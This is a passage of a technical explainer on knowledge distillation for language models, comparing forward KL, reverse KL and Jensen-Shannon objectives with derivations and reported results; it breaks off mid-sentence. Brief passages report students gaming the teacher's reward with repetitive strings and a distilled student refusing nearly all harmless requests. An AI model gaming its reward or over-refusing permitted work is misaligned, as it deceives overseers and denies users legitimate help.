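Some of the teacher's probabilities are too small to affect the cross-entropy even when they are informative. Hinton and colleagues gave the example of a handwritten 2 that the teacher thinks has a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. For another 2, these chances might be reversed. They divided the logits of both models by a temperature *T* during training, then returned the student to *T* = 1. For the first image, *T* = 20 makes a 3 about half as likely as a 2, and a 7 about a third as likely as a 2.

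Write *v* for the teacher's logits, *z* for the student's and *N* for the number of classes. The derivative of the softened loss is the difference between the two models' softened probabilities, divided by *T*:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \frac{\tilde q_i - \tilde p_i}{T}, \qquad \tilde q_i \propto e^{z_i/T}, \quad \tilde p_i \propto e^{v_i/T}$$

When *T* is much larger than the logits, *e*^(*z*/*T*) is approximately 1 + *z*/*T*. If each model's logits also average zero, these terms add up to approximately *N* for both models, and the derivative simplifies to

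$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{z_i - v_i}{N T^2}$$

This is the derivative of a squared difference between logits, up to a constant. High-temperature distillation is therefore logit matching, which Caruana and collaborators had already used. Hinton and colleagues multiplied the softened loss by *T*² when they combined it with a loss on the correct labels, to cancel the *T*² in the denominator.

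In this limit, every class counts equally, however improbable it is, and the two directions of KL become the same objective. The student must then cover even outputs that the teacher would almost never give. A small student may not have the capacity for this, and the teacher's most negative logits could be mostly noise, because its training barely constrains them.

Hinton and colleagues tested this on the MNIST handwritten digits. A large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained normally made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's softened outputs at a temperature of 20, it made 74. Students with at least 300 units in each of their two layers did about equally well at any temperature above 8, but students with 30 did best between 2.5 and 4. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues describe temperature as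 a way to allocate the student's capacity, with moderate values such as 4 directing a small student towards the teacher's top predictions.

Another MNIST experiment shows how much information the small probabilities can carry. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images, so the student could learn about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher gave that class on images of other digits. The student still classified 86.8% of the 1,010 test 3s correctly, and 98.6% after the researchers raised the bias term for the missing class.

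However, copying small probabilities is useful only if the teacher's probabilities are good. Menon and colleagues trained image classifiers of increasing depth and distilled each into the same small student. The deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probability estimates got worse. The 14-layer teacher produced the best student. Adjusting the temperature can partly correct a deeper teacher's probabilities.

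### From words to whole sentences

*Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) applies distillation to machine translation in two ways. The word-level version compares the student's and teacher's next-word distributions at each position of a human translation. The sequence-level version starts from the cross-entropy between their distributions over whole translations. This cross-entropy sums over every possible translation, which is far too many to compute, so Kim and Rush replaced the teacher's distribution with one translation per source sentence. They found that translation by beam search, which extends several promising partial translations in parallel and keeps the best. They then trained the student on these translations with ordinary cross-entropy.

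Their English-to-German results for a student with 84 million parameters and a teacher with 221 million were:

| Model | BLEU, greedy | BLEU, beam search | Perplexity | Probability of greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 | 6.7 | 1.3% |
| Student, no distillation | 14.7 | 17.6 | 8.2 | 0.9% |
| Student, word-level | 15.4 | 17.7 | 8.0 | 1.0% |
| Student, sequence-level | 18.9 | 19.0 | 22.7 | 16.9% |

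BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with human references. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy per word, so lower is better.

The sequence-level student translated much better than the others but copied the teacher's distribution poorly. It gave its greedy output 13 times as much probability as the teacher gave its own, and its perplexity on human translations nearly tripled. This is because the substitution puts all of the target's probability on one sentence, although the loss is still a forward KL. Kim and Rush suggested that the student did well because it didn't waste parameters on the full space of translations. Their result is early evidence against covering everything the teacher might say, at least for a task where one good answer is enough.

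Kim and Rush also noted that sampling translations from the teacher would preserve the original objective. Wen and colleagues later did this and also used the teacher's full distribution at each position. On a task that turns data records into sentences, their forward-KL student scored 46.2 BLEU, compared with 45.5 for Kim and Rush's method. The two methods differ in the choice of sentences and the use of full distributions, so the comparison doesn't separate those effects.

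### The entropy identity

People often say that forward KL makes a student more spread out than its teacher. Zucchet and Linderman proved in October 2026 that, at the end of training, the student's average entropy exceeds the teacher's by exactly the residual divergence.

The proof considers what happens when we multiply all the weights in the student's final layer by 1 + ε, which multiplies every logit by the same factor. In one context, the cross-entropy becomes

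$$C(\varepsilon) = -(1+\varepsilon)\sum_i p_i z_i + \ln \sum_i e^{(1+\varepsilon) z_i}$$

and its derivative at ε = 0 is

$$C'(0) = \sum_i q_i z_i - \sum_i p_i z_i$$

This is the student's average logit under its own probabilities minus its average logit under the teacher's. At a stationary point, no small change to the weights alters the loss to first order, so this difference averages zero over the training contexts.

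Since ln *q*ᵢ is *z*ᵢ minus a constant, ln *Z*, the student's entropy is ln *Z* − Σ*qz* and its cross-entropy with the teacher is ln *Z* − Σ*pz*. They differ only by the quantity that averages zero. Writing the average over contexts as 𝔼, we get

$$\mathbb{E}[H(q)] = \mathbb{E}[C(0)] = \mathbb{E}[H(p)] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q)]$$

For example, suppose a student must give the same distribution in two equally common contexts, where the teacher's distributions are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). The student that minimises forward KL gives their average, (0.7, 0.3). Its entropy is 0.611, which equals the teacher's average entropy of 0.509 plus the average forward KL of 0.102. But in the second context, the student's entropy is lower than the teacher's, which is 0.693. The identity guarantees extra entropy only on average, unless the student can adjust the scale of its logits separately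 in each context.

The proof works even if the student is far from the teacher, and the contexts can come from any fixed source. It requires a softmax whose logits training can rescale, which standard language models have, and a stationary point of the average forward KL. Stopping early can break the equality, and so can weight decay, which leaves the entropy slightly above the cross-entropy because it penalises large weights. With a training temperature other than 1, the equality applies to the softened distributions and doesn't guarantee anything definite about the student at *T* = 1.

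Zucchet and Linderman tested whether entropy equals cross-entropy for the OLMo 2 models, whose developers also released the training data. For models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the two matched closely on the pretraining data after pretraining and on the finetuning data after finetuning. They also matched on the finetuning data before finetuning, which the theory doesn't guarantee. After finetuning, they no longer matched on the pretraining data, which is consistent with the theory because a finetuned model is no longer at a stationary point of the pretraining loss. Entropy and cross-entropy also matched for eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on text from their own training run.

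These tests used human or curated text as the implicit teacher. The entropy of that text is unknown, so the tests confirm the match between entropy and cross-entropy but do not measure the residual divergence. Zucchet and Linderman also trained students on explicit teachers, but low-precision arithmetic froze the parameters that set the overall scale of the logits, so they drew no conclusions about that scale from those runs.

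The student's extra entropy is relative to the teacher, so training with forward KL can still lower the student's entropy. Finetuning, which minimises forward KL, lowered OLMo 2's entropy because the finetuning text was less varied than the pretraining text.

### Mode averaging

The main objection to forward KL is that a student too small to match its teacher will assign probability to outputs the teacher would not produce. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) warns of "overly diffuse distributions", and *KDFP* (2026) warns of responses that are diverse but may be nonsensical. Wen and colleagues call this problem mode averaging, where a mode is a peak in the distribution.

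The usual illustration fits a single bell curve to a teacher that is an equal mixture of two, centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best fit under forward KL has the mixture's mean and variance, so it peaks at 0, where its density is about 28 times the teacher's. A softmax doesn't have this restriction within one context, because it can put separate peaks on any set of tokens. A student language model is more likely to average the teacher's distributions across contexts that it fails to distinguish.

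Suppose the teacher answers a question with "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" half the time, and the student can't use the first word when it chooses the second. Forward KL is lowest when the student starts with "New" or "Los" equally often and follows either one with "York" or "Angeles" equally often. Half its answers are then "New Angeles" or "Los York", which the teacher never gives. The forward KL between whole answers is ln 2, or 0.693. The student's entropy is 1.386, twice the teacher's 0.693, as the identity requires.

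The identity supports part of the objection, since a student that fits worse has more extra entropy. But by the same identity, a residual divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds only 0.01 nats of entropy on average, equivalent to about 1% more equally likely options at each step. That is a small effect compared with the claim by Wen and colleagues that minimising KL forces a student to spread probability "widely over the vocabulary".

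Entropy doesn't show where the extra probability went. In the example with (0.7, 0.3), all of it stayed on outputs the teacher uses. Zucchet and Linderman conclude from the OLMo 2 results that pretrained models leak probability outside the support of the data (the outputs that can occur in it). But equal entropy and cross-entropy could also come from flatter probabilities among legitimate outputs.

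Data processing gives a limit on leakage. If the student gives total probability *w* to outputs the teacher never produces, merging all the other outputs shows that forward KL is at least −ln(1 − *w*), so

$$w \le 1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q)}$$

The "New Angeles" student reaches this limit exactly, with *w* = 0.5. A residual divergence of 0.01 per token allows at most 1% of the probability to leak at each step, but as in the earlier 500-token example, a 1% leak is enough for almost every long response to contain something the teacher would never have written. Mode averaging can therefore ruin long responses even when its effect on each next-token distribution is small.

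The problem can get worse during generation, because the student has to continue from its own mistakes. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) expressed the hope that an accurate model's generated text would have an entropy rate close to its cross-entropy. That is a stronger condition than the identity, which covers only the training contexts. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found instead that entropy per token rose above the cross-entropy on human text as generation went on. They tested base models from several families, the largest with about 70 billion parameters. They attribute the rise to the model occasionally producing a rare token and then having to continue from unfamiliar text. Their fitted trends imply that making a model ten times larger shrinks the gap by only about 11% on prose, but by about half on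 code.

Defenders of forward KL can reply that the sampler can discard unlikely tokens. Cao and colleagues note that such truncation is standard and improves quality, but reduces diversity and raises the cross-entropy. Zucchet and Linderman's results with student models on maths are also consistent with this reply. The students distilled with forward KL were less accurate than the original student at a sampling temperature of 1, but all of them were more accurate at 0.6. The test at 0.6 also allowed longer answers, however.

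### When extra entropy is useful

A spread-out student can be an advantage if a later step selects among its answers. Best-of-N sampling draws *N* responses and keeps the one that scores highest. If the student gives a correct answer 1% of the time, 100 draws have a 63% chance of including one. If it does so 0.001% of the time, the chance is 0.1%. Similarly, reinforcement learning can reinforce a correct answer only after the model has produced one. Zhao and colleagues found that forward-KL students kept more entropy than reverse-KL students and were a more reliable starting point for reinforcement learning.

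Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, formalised what Best-of-N needs. Applied to distillation, their coverage measure is the probability that a response drawn from the teacher is at least *N* times less probable under the student. Lower values are better, and forward KL limits them:

$$\Pr_{y \sim p}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \ge N\right] \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q)}{\ln N - 1} \qquad (N > e)$$

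If the KL over whole responses is 0.5 nats, at most 8.5% of the teacher's responses can be at least *N* = 1,000 times less probable under the student than under the teacher. With a KL of 5 nats, the limit is 85%, which guarantees very little.

Chen and colleagues proved that cross-entropy training can achieve much better coverage than this bound implies. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, KL grew in proportion to response length, but coverage did not get worse. They also found that coverage could worsen during training while KL kept falling, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not always the best for Best-of-N.

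Coverage is also different from entropy. A student that gave every token the same probability would have the highest possible entropy but would almost never write a correct solution. Extra entropy helps later training only if enough of the spread-out probability goes to good answers. A developer can check this by sampling many responses to each problem and counting how many problems the student solves at least once.

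## The case for reverse KL: say only what the teacher would say

Advocates of reverse KL want a small student to reproduce some of its teacher's responses accurately, because it can't reproduce them all. In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued that a large teacher's responses to an open-ended prompt have more modes than a small model can represent. Forward KL therefore leads to mode averaging, whereas reverse KL lets the student skip the rarer modes and concentrate on the main ones. Gu and colleagues preferred this when truthfulness and reliability matter more than variety.

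Under forward KL, the student that can't use the first word of its answer when it chooses the second said "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Reverse KL is infinite for any student that ever gives those answers, so the best student always says "New York" (or always "Los Angeles"). Its reverse KL is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. This student says only what the teacher could say, but it never gives the other answer, which the teacher gives half the time.

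### Surprise minus entropy

Reverse KL splits into two terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p) = -\sum_i q_i \ln p_i \; - \; H(q)$$

The sum is the average negative log-probability that the teacher assigns to the student's outputs, and *H*(*q*) is the student's entropy. For student A in the three-token example, the sum is 0.704 and the entropy is 0.613. Subtracting the entropy from the sum gives a reverse KL of 0.092, calculated from the unrounded values.

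Minimising surprise alone would put all the student's probability on the teacher's most likely token, for a surprise of 0.511. That student has zero entropy, so its reverse KL is also 0.511. A perfect copy of the teacher has a higher surprise, 0.898, but its entropy is also 0.898, so its reverse KL is zero. The entropy term therefore makes matching the teacher the best solution, provided the student can match it.

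Minimizing reverse KL is equivalent to a reinforcement learning problem in which the student's reward for an output is the teacher's log-probability of that output, plus a bonus for entropy. Developers can therefore reuse their reinforcement learning software. However, they need the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, so a teacher that returns only its own text isn't enough.

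The gradient supports the argument about small students, but it also exposes a weakness. The derivative of reverse KL with respect to a token's logit is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p)}{\partial z_j} = q_j\left(\ln\frac{q_j}{p_j} - \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p)\right)$$

Because of the factor *q*ⱼ, training barely adjusts tokens that already have very low probability under the student. Luong, Tran and Chen, in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, regard this as an advantage with large vocabularies, since little of the training goes to tens of thousands of improbable tokens. In their simulation, the two directions of KL reached similar solutions with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, but reverse KL converged much faster with 50,000.

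Reverse KL corrects the student only weakly when the student gives a token far too little probability. Suppose student B gives its third token a probability of one in a million, while the teacher gives it 10%. Forward KL pushes that token's logit up with a gradient of magnitude 0.1. Reverse KL also pushes it up, but with a gradient of about 0.000012, more than 8,000 times smaller.

### MiniLLM

Gu and colleagues applied reverse KL to whole responses. Each token in a response written by the student earns a reward

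$$r_t = \ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \ln q(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

which is positive if the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does. A token also affects everything that comes after it, so the gradient credits it with its own reward plus all later ones:

$$\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q} \sum_t \big(r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T\big)\, \nabla \ln q(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

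This estimate is noisy, and training with it also led the student to stop early. The average reward for a token is minus the KL in its context, which is never positive, so long responses tend to accumulate low totals. Small students also learned to produce repetitive phrases that the teacher scored highly.

Gu and colleagues made three changes. They computed each token's immediate reward by summing over the vocabulary instead of using only the sampled token. They sampled each token of the training text from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student, and they averaged the later rewards instead of adding them. For a GPT-2 student with about 125 million parameters, the full method scored 24.6 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference response. It scored 14.7 without the averaging, 20.4 without the mixture, and 23.7 without the vocabulary sum.

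They tested MiniLLM on instruction following, with students from 120 million to 7 billion parameters. On one test set, GPT-4 gave the largest student's responses 76.4% of the score it gave the reference answers. The figure was 73.7% for a student trained with forward KL at each token, 73.6% for one trained on the teacher's text, and 79.0% for the 13-billion-parameter teacher. However, MiniLLM also changed the source of the training text, so these results can't show how much of the gain came from reverse KL.

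### One on-policy update

The version that became popular in 2025 is simpler. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from October of that year, describes an update with four steps:

1. The student writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the software records the log-probability it gave each token.
2. The teacher reads each response in a single pass and returns its own log-probability for each of those tokens.
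3. The software subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's, which gives the reward *r*ₜ.
4. The optimiser makes tokens with positive rewards more likely in their contexts and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

For student A, the reward is ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.288 for the top token and ln 2 = 0.693 for each of the other two. The student samples the top token 80% of the time, so the average reward is −0.092, which is the negative of the reverse KL. Repeated updates move probability from the top token to the other two.

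When training makes several updates from one batch of responses, it has to correct for how the student has changed since generating them. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* weights each reward by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and clips the ratio to prevent large updates.

Thinking Machines Lab illustrated the rewards with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as arithmetic and ignored that the ice would melt. The teacher's log-probabilities penalised the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it was entirely predictable from the text before it.

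This method credits each token only with its immediate reward *r*ₜ and ignores later rewards, which in reinforcement learning terms is a discount factor of zero. Thinking Machines Lab tried higher discount factors and found no improvement. Zucchet and Linderman note that ignoring later rewards biases the gradient but greatly reduces its noise.

The omission can even help, because the full gradient favors tokens after which the two models agree closely, as *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* showed. Refusals could well benefit from this, because their wording is formulaic. In a safety experiment by Strauss, Fowl and Razin, the full gradient led a 1.7-billion-parameter student to refuse nearly all of a set of harmless requests, although its teacher refused only 17.5% of them. Token-level training avoided the problem. The same bias may explain the short and repetitive text in Gu and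 colleagues' early runs.

Those runs also complicate Thinking Machines Lab's claim that reverse KL is "unhackable" because a low value always means behaviour the teacher considers likely. Reverse KL fell during the failed runs too, while the students learned to write repeated or meaningless strings. A falling value therefore doesn't show that the responses are getting better, although a value near zero over whole responses does mean that the student behaves like the teacher.

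### Results with Qwen3

Alibaba's Qwen3 models did much to popularise on-policy distillation. Their developers first train a small student on text written by larger models, and then have it write its own responses and match the teacher's probabilities on them. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares this second stage with reinforcement learning for an 8-billion-parameter student:

| Training | AIME 2024 (maths) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | GPU hours |
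|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher with a tenth of the computation, but it requires an existing, stronger teacher. The results are weaker evidence for reverse KL in particular. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which reuses the recipe, describes the objective as "the KL divergence" without giving a direction.

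Thinking Machines Lab reports using reverse KL to train a Qwen3-8B-Base model that had reached 60% on AIME 2024 after finetuning on 400,000 prompts with responses from another model. About 150 on-policy updates raised the score to 70%. The lab estimates that reaching 70% through more finetuning would have taken 9 times as much computation if the teacher's responses already existed, and 30 times as much if they had to be generated. These ratios depend on extrapolating the finetuning curve to 2 million prompts, which the lab didn't run.

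In a cleaner comparison, the lab trained a model with reinforcement learning, then distilled the result back into the model it had started from. The student matched the teacher's performance in 7 to 10 times fewer updates than reinforcement learning had taken. Reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole response, while distillation gives one for every token.

The lab also used on-policy distillation to restore instruction-following ability that a model had partly lost in finetuning. Finetuning Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation with the original model as the teacher then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the company score to 41%.

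These runs all began with a student that could already produce much of what the teacher would say. The lab explains that finetuning, a form of forward KL, makes new tokens possible, and that reverse KL then selects among them. Strauss and colleagues tested students without that preparation by asking them to complete code using programming interfaces published after the students' release. The students learned the new interfaces from on-policy training with forward KL but struggled with reverse KL. When the student was already fairly competent at a task, reverse KL matched or outperformed forward KL, especially if the teacher was much larger.

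### Mode collapse

The main objection to reverse KL is that the student drops some of the teacher's good alternatives, which researchers call mode collapse. The "New York" student is an extreme case, since the teacher gives "Los Angeles" the same probability. Gu and colleagues reported little reduction in diversity, measured by the share of distinct four-word sequences in the responses and the loss on the test data. They did not measure whether a student gives different answers to the same prompt, arguing that one correct answer is enough for many uses.

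Later measurements do show a loss of entropy. Jin and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B into a 1.7-billion-parameter student with on-policy reverse KL and had both models solve competition problems. The teacher had an entropy of at least 1.0 at 18.5% of its tokens, compared with 6.8% for the student. These high-entropy tokens often occur where a solution could proceed in several ways.

Luong and colleagues compared the two directions of KL on fixed responses. The reverse-KL student was more confident than both the teacher and the forward-KL student. Its average confidence in its predictions was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for the forward-KL student. Its share of distinct word pairs was lower, at 0.600 compared with 0.755. A third measure, based on the similarity between responses, barely differed between the two students.

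They traced part of the overconfidence to a shortcut in the objective. Pick one token as the target, normally the next token of the training response, and call it *m*. Reverse KL then equals

$$\mathrm{KL}(\tilde q \parallel \tilde p) + (1-q_m)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat q \parallel \hat p)$$

where the tildes mark the two-outcome distributions of "target" and "anything else", and the hats mark the distributions over the other tokens, rescaled to sum to one. The student can shrink the penalty for errors among the other tokens simply by raising *q*ₘ.

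Student B shows the effect. It gives the top token 0.6, as the teacher does, so its entire reverse KL of 0.115 (0.4 × 0.288) comes from the other two tokens. But the derivative for the top token's logit is −0.069, so training raises a probability that is already correct. Under forward KL, that derivative is zero.

### Two remedies

Luong and colleagues remove the shortcut by replacing the factor (1 − *q*ₘ) with a constant, usually 0.5 or 1. They call the result diversity-aware reverse KL and tested it on instruction following, again with fixed responses. The table gives average ROUGE-L over five test sets:

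| Teacher and student | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Diversity-aware reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5B to 0.1B | 16.66 | 19.34 | 20.83 |
| GPT-2, 1.5B to 0.3B | 19.55 | 20.51 | 21.51 |
| OPT, 6.7B to 1.3B | 20.91 | 21.07 | 23.11 |

Ordinary reverse KL beat forward KL by the widest margin for the smallest student, as expected from the capacity argument, and by almost nothing for the OPT student. The modified version beat both every time. Its main benefit seems to be better responses, since it increased diversity only slightly, raising the share of distinct word pairs from 0.601 to 0.622, still far below forward KL's 0.755.

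Jin and colleagues instead add forward KL where the teacher is uncertain. Their method uses reverse KL at every token, plus forward KL over the teacher's 16 most likely tokens wherever its entropy exceeds 0.8. That is roughly 15% to 20% of positions. They trained three students on maths problems and sampled eight answers to each question in six benchmarks:

| Student | Gain in average accuracy | Gain in questions solved at least once |
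|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.16 points | 1.37 points |
| 1.7B | 0.99 points | 2.39 points |
| 4B | 1.80 points | 5.05 points |

The gains are over on-policy reverse KL. The larger gains in questions solved at least once suggest that the students recovered some alternatives, but some of the benchmarks are small. More than half of the 4B student's 5.05-point gain comes from solving three extra questions on each of AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

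Jin and colleagues also tried a plain entropy bonus, which kept the 1.7B student's entropy about as high as their method did. But accuracy was lower on all four benchmarks they compared, and the student matched the teacher less closely where the teacher was uncertain. The extra entropy therefore has to be at the right tokens. Adding forward KL at every token did nearly as well as their method, so the case for including some forward KL is clearer than the case for the entropy threshold.

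### When reverse KL raises entropy

Reverse KL can make a student more varied than its teacher. Zucchet and Linderman showed this with a toy language model that gives each context a fixed random vector and computes next-token probabilities from it with a single layer of weights. All contexts share those weights, so with too many contexts the student can't match the teacher in each one. Reverse KL usually left the student with less entropy than the teacher, but the student ended up with more entropy when there were too many contexts or when the teacher spread its probability over too many tokens.

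A student that must give the same distribution in two equally common contexts shows both outcomes. Forward KL leads it to the ordinary average of the teacher's two distributions. Reverse KL leads it to their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one:

| Teacher's two distributions | Teacher's average entropy | Entropy after forward KL | Entropy after reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.375 | 0.568 | 0.306 |
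| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.509 | 0.611 | 0.562 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Reverse KL lowers entropy only in the top row, where one of the contexts makes the second token nearly impossible. In the bottom row, the two contexts conflict so strongly that the student can only spread its probability across tokens.

The split into surprise and entropy explains why a diffuse teacher has this effect. If the teacher gives every token nearly the same probability, its surprise barely depends on which token the student produces. The entropy term then dominates and pushes the student to spread out its distribution. Zucchet and Linderman proved that the two directions of KL become equivalent in the limit of a completely flat teacher. They are also equivalent to first order when the student is already close to the teacher.

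In their experiments with real language models, reverse KL never raised average entropy. The simple picture may therefore hold for most practical distillation, though entropy could still rise in particular contexts.

### Collapse in self-distillation

Reverse KL is riskier in self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student. The teacher sees extra information, such as feedback on an earlier attempt, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions without that information. The extra information makes the teacher more certain, so the student becomes more certain too. If developers then update the teacher from the student, the next teacher starts with less entropy, and entropy can keep falling with each update.

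Zucchet and Linderman observed this when they trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct on multiple-choice chemistry questions, using a moving average of recent versions of the student as the teacher. Entropy stayed stable with the default divergence, which is midway between forward and reverse KL, but it collapsed with reverse KL and performance suffered. Entropy also collapsed under the default divergence when the teacher was always the latest student. When entropy didn't collapse, accuracy varied by only a few percentage points across settings. They ran each setting only once but reached similar conclusions on school maths problems.

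They add that other papers on self-distillation haven't found reverse KL to work best. Shenfeld and collaborators reported using reverse KL, but their code used forward KL. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) still chose reverse KL for maths in *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures*, because they found training more stable with it, but they used Jensen-Shannon for their other tasks.

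Forward KL can fail by making the student less certain than its teacher. In *E²-OPSD*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation from a fixed teacher that saw the worked solution. Under forward KL, the student's entropy rose above the teacher's and stayed there. Their method therefore uses forward KL at tokens where the student has less entropy than the teacher and reverse KL where it has more. It improved maths scores by up to 4.3 points, but it also replaced the worked solution with one to a similar problem, so the gain may not come from the switch in direction alone.

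## The case for Jensen-Shannon and other compromises

Forward KL can lead a small student to answer "New Angeles", and reverse KL can lead it to drop "Los Angeles". Supporters of Jensen-Shannon attribute both errors to the fact that KL averages over only one model's outputs, so mistakes on outputs that only the other model favours barely affect it. Jensen-Shannon averages over both models, and Wen and colleagues argued that this helps the student learn the teacher's distribution better. Other researchers prefer a measure that developers can adjust to any point between forward and reverse KL.

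### The gradient of Jensen-Shannon

With *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2, the derivative of Jensen-Shannon with respect to a token's logit is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{JS}}{\partial z_j} = \tfrac12\, q_j\left(\ln\frac{q_j}{m_j} - \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel m)\right)$$

This is half the reverse-KL derivative with the mixture in place of the teacher. (The mixture also changes as *q* changes, but those terms cancel.)

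If the teacher gives zero probability to a token that the student does not, reverse KL is infinite, but in Jensen-Shannon *m*ⱼ is half of *q*ⱼ, so ln(*q*ⱼ/*m*ⱼ) is only ln 2. For a teacher of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and a student of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the derivative with respect to the third token's logit is 0.034, so training lowers that token's probability at a moderate rate. If the student's probability for a token approaches zero while the teacher's stays positive, the logarithm goes to minus infinity, but it is multiplied by *q*ⱼ, which shrinks fast enough that the derivative goes to zero.

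When the student gives almost no probability to a token the teacher favors, the Jensen-Shannon gradient stays finite but is so small that training barely corrects the mistake. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and the student has them the wrong way round. The gradient on the first token's logit has a magnitude of 0.998 under forward KL, 0.014 under reverse KL and 0.003 under Jensen-Shannon. Jensen-Shannon therefore works best on a student that already resembles its teacher.

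### Four text tasks

In 2023, Wen and colleagues compared four divergences on four tasks: describing data records (DART), summarising news articles (XSum), translating English into Romanian (WMT16) and continuing conversations (Commonsense Dialogue). The students had six layers for summarisation and four for the other tasks. For each task, every student started from the same pre-distilled model, which had already learned from reference texts and the teacher's word probabilities and internal representations.

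| Task and score | Teacher | Starting student | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART, BLEU4 | 48.56 | 45.60 | 46.24 | 45.63 | 46.85 | 46.95 |
| XSum, ROUGE-L | 37.18 | 32.55 | 33.71 | 33.92 | 34.03 | 34.10 |
| WMT16, BLEU4 | 25.82 | 20.68 | 21.45 | 20.46 | 21.91 | 21.73 |
| Dialogue, BLEU1 | 11.67 | 9.95 | 9.81 | 10.48 | 11.55 | 11.39 |

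Both symmetric measures beat both directions of KL in every row. The better symmetric measure leads the better KL by 0.71 points on DART, 0.18 on summaries, 0.46 on translation and 1.07 on dialogue. The dialogue result is the most impressive because Jensen-Shannon closed nearly all of the gap to the teacher. The summarisation lead is tiny, and a few other scores reverse the order, such as the translation error rate, which was lowest for forward KL. Wen and colleagues reported one run per model but said that repeated preliminary runs were generally consistent.

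The two KL columns are better evidence for compromise than the margins are. Forward KL beat reverse KL on translation and DART but lost to it on summaries and dialogue. To measure how varied the teacher's answers were, Wen and colleagues sampled five for each input and calculated the share of word pairs that were distinct. It was 23% for translation, 26% for DART, 36% for summaries and 81% for dialogue. Forward KL thus did better on the tasks where the teacher's answers varied less. A developer who picks a symmetric measure doesn't have to know in advance how varied the teacher's answers will be.

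They also checked whether the symmetric measures fall between forward and reverse KL, measuring coverage by the probability that the student gives to the teacher's samples. Forward KL covered the teacher better than reverse KL on every task. Jensen-Shannon fell in between on three tasks and was marginally better than both on DART. Total variation was less of a compromise, with worse coverage than reverse KL on translation and the same coverage on dialogue.

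Two details weaken the comparison. The forward-KL student trained on the teacher's text, the reverse-KL student on its own, and the two students with symmetric measures on both, so training on both kinds of text may explain some of the symmetric measures' lead. The Jensen-Shannon code also mixed the teacher's and student's distributions equally at every token, which Wen and colleagues later acknowledged was a mistake in their sequence-level decomposition. The result is still evidence for the token-level loss that most developers would write.

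### Generalised Jensen-Shannon

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, made the balance adjustable with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{JS}_\lambda = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel m_\lambda) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel m_\lambda), \qquad m_\lambda = \lambda p + (1-\lambda) q$$

Ordinary Jensen-Shannon has λ = 0.5. As λ approaches 0, the divergence divided by λ approaches forward KL, and as λ approaches 1, the divergence divided by 1 − λ approaches reverse KL. The divergence is finite for any λ strictly between 0 and 1. Student B, whose forward KL is infinite, has a divergence of 0.024 at λ = 0.1, or 0.24 after dividing by λ.

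Agarwal and colleagues distilled a T5 model of about 3 billion parameters into much smaller ones, using forward KL, reverse KL and generalised Jensen-Shannon with λ set to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Generalised Jensen-Shannon beat both directions of KL on English-to-German translation, though its advantage was smaller when the student was larger. Forward KL did well on school maths problems. For instruction tuning, reverse KL did much better than forward KL. On news summaries, the choice of divergence mattered when the student sampled at a temperature of 1 but made little difference when it always took the most probable token. The team concluded that the best divergence depends on the task.

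### Skewed KL

Ko, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *DistiLLM*, kept a single KL term but mixed a little of the first distribution into the second:

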